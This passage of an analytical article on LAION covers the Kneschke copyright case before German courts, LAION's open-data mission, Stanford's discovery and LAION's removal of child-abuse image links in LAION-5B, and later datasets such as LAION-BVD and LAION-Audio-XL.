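The appeal court held that Kneschke had not shown that the ban was machine-readable in the second half of 2021, so LAION could also rely on the general mining exception. This part of the ruling is more important for other AI developers because companies can use that exception too.

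Legal scholars had already objected to the regional court's approach, and the court answered several of their objections. Hanjo Hamann argued that it is circular to expect AI to check for opt-outs, because the check would itself be a form of data mining, and one would have to use the exception to find out whether one was allowed to use it. The court replied that copyright restricts copying, not analysis, and that a program could check a page while making only fleeting copies, which the law permits anyway.

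Haimo Schack went further and argued that the general mining exception should not apply to AI training data at all. In Schack's view, the exception covers extracting information hidden in data, whereas AI developers want the creative content of the works and ultimately want to make products that compete with them. The court doubted that anyone could separate hidden information from creative content in digital works. This is a weak answer, because courts already have to draw a similar line, often with difficulty, between an author's expression, which copyright protects, and facts and ideas, which everyone is free to use.

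The court's other, better answer to Schack was to separate compiling a dataset from training a model, and both from using the finished model to make pictures. Only the compiling was at issue. At that stage LAION's software extracted one piece of information from Kneschke's photograph, how well it matched its description, and this would count as information under Schack's definition too. LG Hamburg pointed out that even Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober, whose study for a German authors' rights group opposes applying the exception to generative AI training, accept that it may well cover compiling datasets beforehand.

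### At the Federal Court of Justice

The appeal court allowed a further appeal, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, heard it on 3 September 2026 under the case number I ZR 281/25. According to an AFP report of the hearing, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, published by Unternehmen-Heute, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy in the legal sense. He said that only the making of the dataset mattered, whether or not anyone later trained AI on it. The remaining question was whether an exception justified the copy.

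Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data, because data mining means evaluating large quantities of data and LAION's filtering software had processed one picture and one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the filtering a textbook example of data mining, because it produced information about whether picture and text matched.

The German wording favours LAION, since section 44b defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works. It would also be strange to treat each comparison separately when LAION made billions of them to build a single dataset. But the German wording is not decisive, because the exception comes from an EU directive. Koch said the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The German judges would then wait for its answer before deciding Kneschke's claim.

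After the hearing the court said it would announce the date of its decision later. On 23 November the news site Zeitgeistish reported in *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) that the date would be 17 December 2026. That report is the only source for the date, and the case was still pending in early December. If the judges refer the case to Luxembourg, their next decision will be a set of questions, and Kneschke and LAION may have to wait much longer for a final ruling.

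## The mission of open datasets and models, and how far the releases met it

LAION describes itself on its home page as a nonprofit research network that builds "open datasets, models, and tools for reproducible machine-learning research and public education". The aim is to let people outside the large companies inspect, repeat and build on AI research.

### What "open" means in practice

LAION is most open with its models. It publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the training code and tests. Anyone can run the models, or retrain them if they have the data and enough computing power.

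The datasets come with more conditions. Re-LAION-5B, the current version of LAION-5B, is still a table of links and metadata. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, but people who want the table must state where they work and agree to use it for research, according to LAION's (2024) release announcement. LAION also strongly advises against using it in industry or for finished products.

Links also go dead. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), David Thiel told Hendrix that about 30 percent of the LAION-5B links his team checked no longer worked. Thiel was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online technology. He was looking mainly at sexual images, so the rate may differ for other pictures. Still, two laboratories that download LAION-5B in different years will train on different images, which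 makes experiments harder to repeat exactly.

Access to LAION-BVD, the video dataset of 2026, varies by part. Anyone can download its 1.3 billion links. LAION's *Dataset Versions* also offers short clips, sound recordings and still frames as media files, although LAION had stressed in 2024 that it never distributed images itself. According to *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026), only research institutions that accept the terms of use can get the full videos. LAION's release post rules out all commercial use. LAION-BVD would not count as open under the usual definition of open-source software, which forbids such restrictions. But outsiders can still inspect much of it, which matters more to Schuhmann's case for openness.

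### AI as a superpower

Schuhmann explained his case to devmio by comparing AI to a superpower. If only a few governments and companies had superpowers, he argued, the governments might mean well, but the companies would mainly want to sell their products and could cut off anyone whose request might compete with one of them. He thinks most people are "relatively nice" and those who want to do harm are clearly a minority. If everyone had superpowers, the majority could stop that minority, or at least limit the damage, and would otherwise use their powers for art, music, games and work.

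He admitted that the argument depends on an optimistic view of people. It also depends on whether people with a superpower can stop or repair the harm that someone else does with one, and he said much less about that. If they cannot, the size of the well-meaning majority hardly matters. If ten million people use an image generator and one in ten thousand wants to hurt someone with it, that is a thousand people. The rest cannot take back a faked sexual picture of a real person once it has spread.

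The interviewer asked whether everyone should have unrestricted access. Schuhmann replied that secrecy would be worse. He predicted that a few large companies would improve their image generators in private until they could fake anything, and then a model would leak or somebody would copy it. Society would be completely unprepared, he said, and university researchers would have had no chance to study the code and find its problems.

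LAION's history supports part of this reply. OpenAI kept CLIP's training data to itself, and within months a group of volunteers was building a replacement. But LAION was one of the copiers, so it cannot assume the copying would have happened anyway. Image generators spread as fast as they did partly because LAION gave away the data. Even if secrecy lasts only a few years, governments could use that time to write laws and researchers could build better safeguards. Schuhmann's reply works best for harms, such as fake news photographs, that people can learn to deal with by seeing crude early examples. It does not help much when the early versions already do serious damage.

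Schuhmann also made the narrower, easier-to-test claim that outsiders can find faults in open data and get them fixed. His example was Have I Been Trained, an online tool that lets artists check whether their work is in LAION-5B. They can then ask the website hosting it to remove it. LAION made a similar point in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, where it asked lawmakers to protect open-source AI and argued that open AI "promotes safety through transparency". But LAION also proposed testing the highest-risk systems in a secure, controlled environment, which is hard to reconcile with giving everyone a superpower.

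### How Stanford searched for abuse images

The most serious test of this claim concerned images of child sexual abuse. LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that links to such images might have got past their filters. That year, Vencu wrote on Discord that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

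Thiel's team at Stanford began its search around September 2023, after a tip from an AI researcher, Alex Champandard. US law does not allow most researchers to look for or view abuse images, so the team worked with digital fingerprints, short codes that a program calculates from a picture and compares with those of known abuse images.

For the report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel's team searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), starting with the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexual. The team sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft fingerprinting service, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, checked the matches. The team then used the lists of numbers that CLIP had produced for each picture to find hundreds of thousands of similar entries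 to send to PhotoDNA.

The team used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database. It also compared the exact file fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. LAION's openness helped at almost every step, because it had published the ratings, the CLIP numbers and the file fingerprints.

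The team found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Each confirmed entry linked to a picture of a real child's abuse. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found, because many links were dead and some pictures were ambiguous.

### LAION's response

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) called this a temporary step to make sure the datasets were safe. It later complained that it had heard of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers normally give the people responsible a chance to fix a problem before making it public. But LAION and Hugging Face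 had taken seven months to deal with the earlier warning they received.

If LAION had deleted only the few thousand rows that linked to abuse images, anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have found those links by comparing it with the new one. LAION therefore hid them among about 65 million other removals, all pairs that its software rated as very probably sexual and whose text contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million pairs, which removes most of the remaining sexual images.

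LAION published Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, on 30 August 2024. LAION's main partners were the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the web, and the Canadian centre. Together they supplied 16.2 million fingerprints, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with fingerprints of its own images, so its staff never had to open a suspected link. LAION found and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children.

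LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, and said it refuted claims of "many thousands". The figure is easier to defend as a bound on known images than as a refutation, because a list of known images omits any that nobody has reported, and an exact fingerprint no longer matches if somebody has changed the picture even slightly. Stanford's count of suspected entries was about a thousand higher. The removal of 65 million other pairs may have eliminated some of the remaining links to abuse images, but nobody knows how many.

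Schuhmann was right that outsiders can find faults in open data. Nobody outside OpenAI could have searched the data behind DALL-E in the same way, and Thiel suspects that closed datasets have the same problem to varying degrees. But outsiders did not find the problem in LAION-5B until almost 21 months after its release, and finding it required a team with access to tools and databases that most researchers do not have.

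LAION could also have found many of these links itself. It had calculated the fingerprints of its images in early 2023, for research into how attackers might tamper with the dataset, and needed only lists of known abuse images' fingerprints to compare them with. Thiel said LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-safety organisation while building LAION-5B. In its announcement, LAION now recommends such lists to anyone who compiles data from the web.

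Outsiders have found other faults that would have been very hard to study in a closed dataset. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2026) used automatic tools to draw more than 276 million boxes around people in the dataset's images and label each person's apparent gender and ethnicity. They found that the data disproportionately linked men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, with crime. According to a summary by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, simple counts of what appeared together in the data could account for 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

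### What nobody can take back

LAION could not delete other people's copies of LAION-5B, only its own files, so it asked everyone who had the dataset to delete or clean it. It had no way to check whether they did. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* noted that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop distributing when no central authority hosts the data.

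The trained models are a bigger problem, because deleting a link from LAION-5B does not change a model that has already learned from the picture. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models. He estimated that people had made thousands of models from the 2022 version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, often by training it further on sexual images. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make sexual pictures of schoolchildren.

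Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted hosting sites to stop offering versions of the model without safeguards. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). But in a November 2024 case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), an AI policy nonprofit, Thorn reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way of making such images in dark-web abuse communities.

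The abuse images in LAION-5B were only part of the reason Stable Diffusion could generate such material. Its developers had also trained it on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, and a model can combine the two. Thiel concluded that the abuse images probably still had some influence, but did not measure how much. A dataset with no illegal links could therefore have produced a model with much the same ability. This is strong evidence against the superpower argument, because the people who meant well found the problem, published it and cleaned the data, but could not stop others from using the models.

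### From pictures to conversation, video and sound

In 2023 LAION organised a second large volunteer project, Open Assistant, to collect example conversations for training chatbots. A website gave volunteers one small task at a time, such as writing a question, answering one as if they were the chatbot, or ranking other people's answers. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) reported in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

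Crawling@Home had about 100 volunteers and mostly needed their computers. Open Assistant needed people to write, and it showed that LAION could attract far more volunteers when the work required no technical skill. In a survey of contributors, 89 percent were men and the median age was 26, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

In 2025 LAION released EmoNet, a set of emotion-recognition tools it made with Intel. The developers used AI to generate voice recordings and more than 200,000 pictures of faces, and psychology experts labelled part of the collection using 40 categories of emotion. In tests on voices, models recognised intense emotions such as anger much more easily than quiet states such as concentration.

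LAION-BVD, released in 2026, is much larger. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected links to YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion from Common Crawl, tried to download 130 million videos and got 80 million. They used 2,000 virtual servers and a residential proxy network, which routes downloads through home internet connections. They noted that video platforms can restrict access, which the proxies presumably helped them get around. LAION nevertheless asks users of the dataset to respect the platforms' terms.

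The project page by Hochlehnert and colleagues lists the dataset's length as 10 million hours, while the title of LAION's blog post has 13 million. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because 80 million videos with an average length of 10.1 minutes would last 13.5 million hours, which matches the figure in the current version of the paper. The project page still carries the paper's old title, so its number is probably out of date. Only a small part of the material, 55 million clips totalling 168,000 hours, has captions for training video models.

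Hochlehnert and colleagues trained a model on 10 million of these clips and compared it with one trained on the same number from InternVid, an earlier open dataset. According to LAION's blog post, the first model scored 3.3 percentage points higher on average in tests of recognising actions and matching videos to text. The paper's main figure is 2.1 points (62.3 against 60.2 percent). The smaller figure is fairer, because for that comparison the researchers averaged each trained model's weights with those of the CLIP model it started from, as InternVid's developers had done. It may still slightly overstate the advantage of LAION's data, since the researchers tried five mixing ratios for their own model but only an equal mix for InternVid's.

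The researchers added no safety filters when they collected the videos, because the platforms already moderate what people upload. This is surprising, because Stanford had traced some of the abuse images in LAION-5B to mainstream social media sites, which also moderate uploads. LAION itself had concluded in 2024 that anyone compiling web data should check it against lists of known abuse material. The paper describes no such check. Only research institutions can get the full videos, but this restriction does not show that the videos are safe.

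*LAION-Audio-XL*, the sound collection of November 2026, started with 1.48 billion recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Its developers removed duplicates and kept a more varied selection. The final dataset contains 365 million recordings from that selection, each up to 30 seconds long, totalling 1.39 million hours. AI models wrote most of the descriptions. LAION is releasing the audio where the licence allows it, but only links, descriptions and metadata for the recordings it collected itself from the web.

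The developers used the data to train CLAP2, a family of five models that do for sound what CLIP does for pictures. The largest averaged 53.6 percent on 30 tests, against 35.2 percent for LAION-CLAP, an earlier model. Most of the gain came from speech, where the score rose from 26.4 to 54.6 percent. On tests of other sounds, such as street noise, it did no better than LAION-CLAP, scoring 27.9 percent against 28.3.

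*LAION-Audio-XL* also estimated how to divide a computing budget C between the size of a model, N, and the number of recordings it processes in training, D:

N ∝ C^0.405 and D ∝ C^0.583

With ten times the computing power, the best choice would be a model about 2.5 times as large that processes about 3.8 times as many recordings. The exponents behind these estimates come from only five model sizes, so they are rough. Still, they suggest that the universities and small laboratories LAION wants to help should generally put more of their limited computing power into processing data than into larger models.

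### A public "CERN for AI"

Schuhmann also wanted Europe to build a public computing centre for open AI research, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. He told devmio that a billion euros would probably pay for it. Anyone, including companies and universities, could use it if they let experts and members of the open-source community review their work and released all their papers, models and datasets under a fully open licence. Companies could still adapt the models privately on their own machines. In 2023 LAION launched a petition for a publicly funded, democratically controlled facility, as Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* reported. Hahn's *Open-source AI* described the petition as a response to an open letter that had called for a pause in developing large AI models. The petition does not appear to have led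 to such a centre. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a planned €20 billion programme of AI computing centres to a CERN for AI. That programme was a partnership with industry, however, and did not adopt Schuhmann's rule that users must publish everything.
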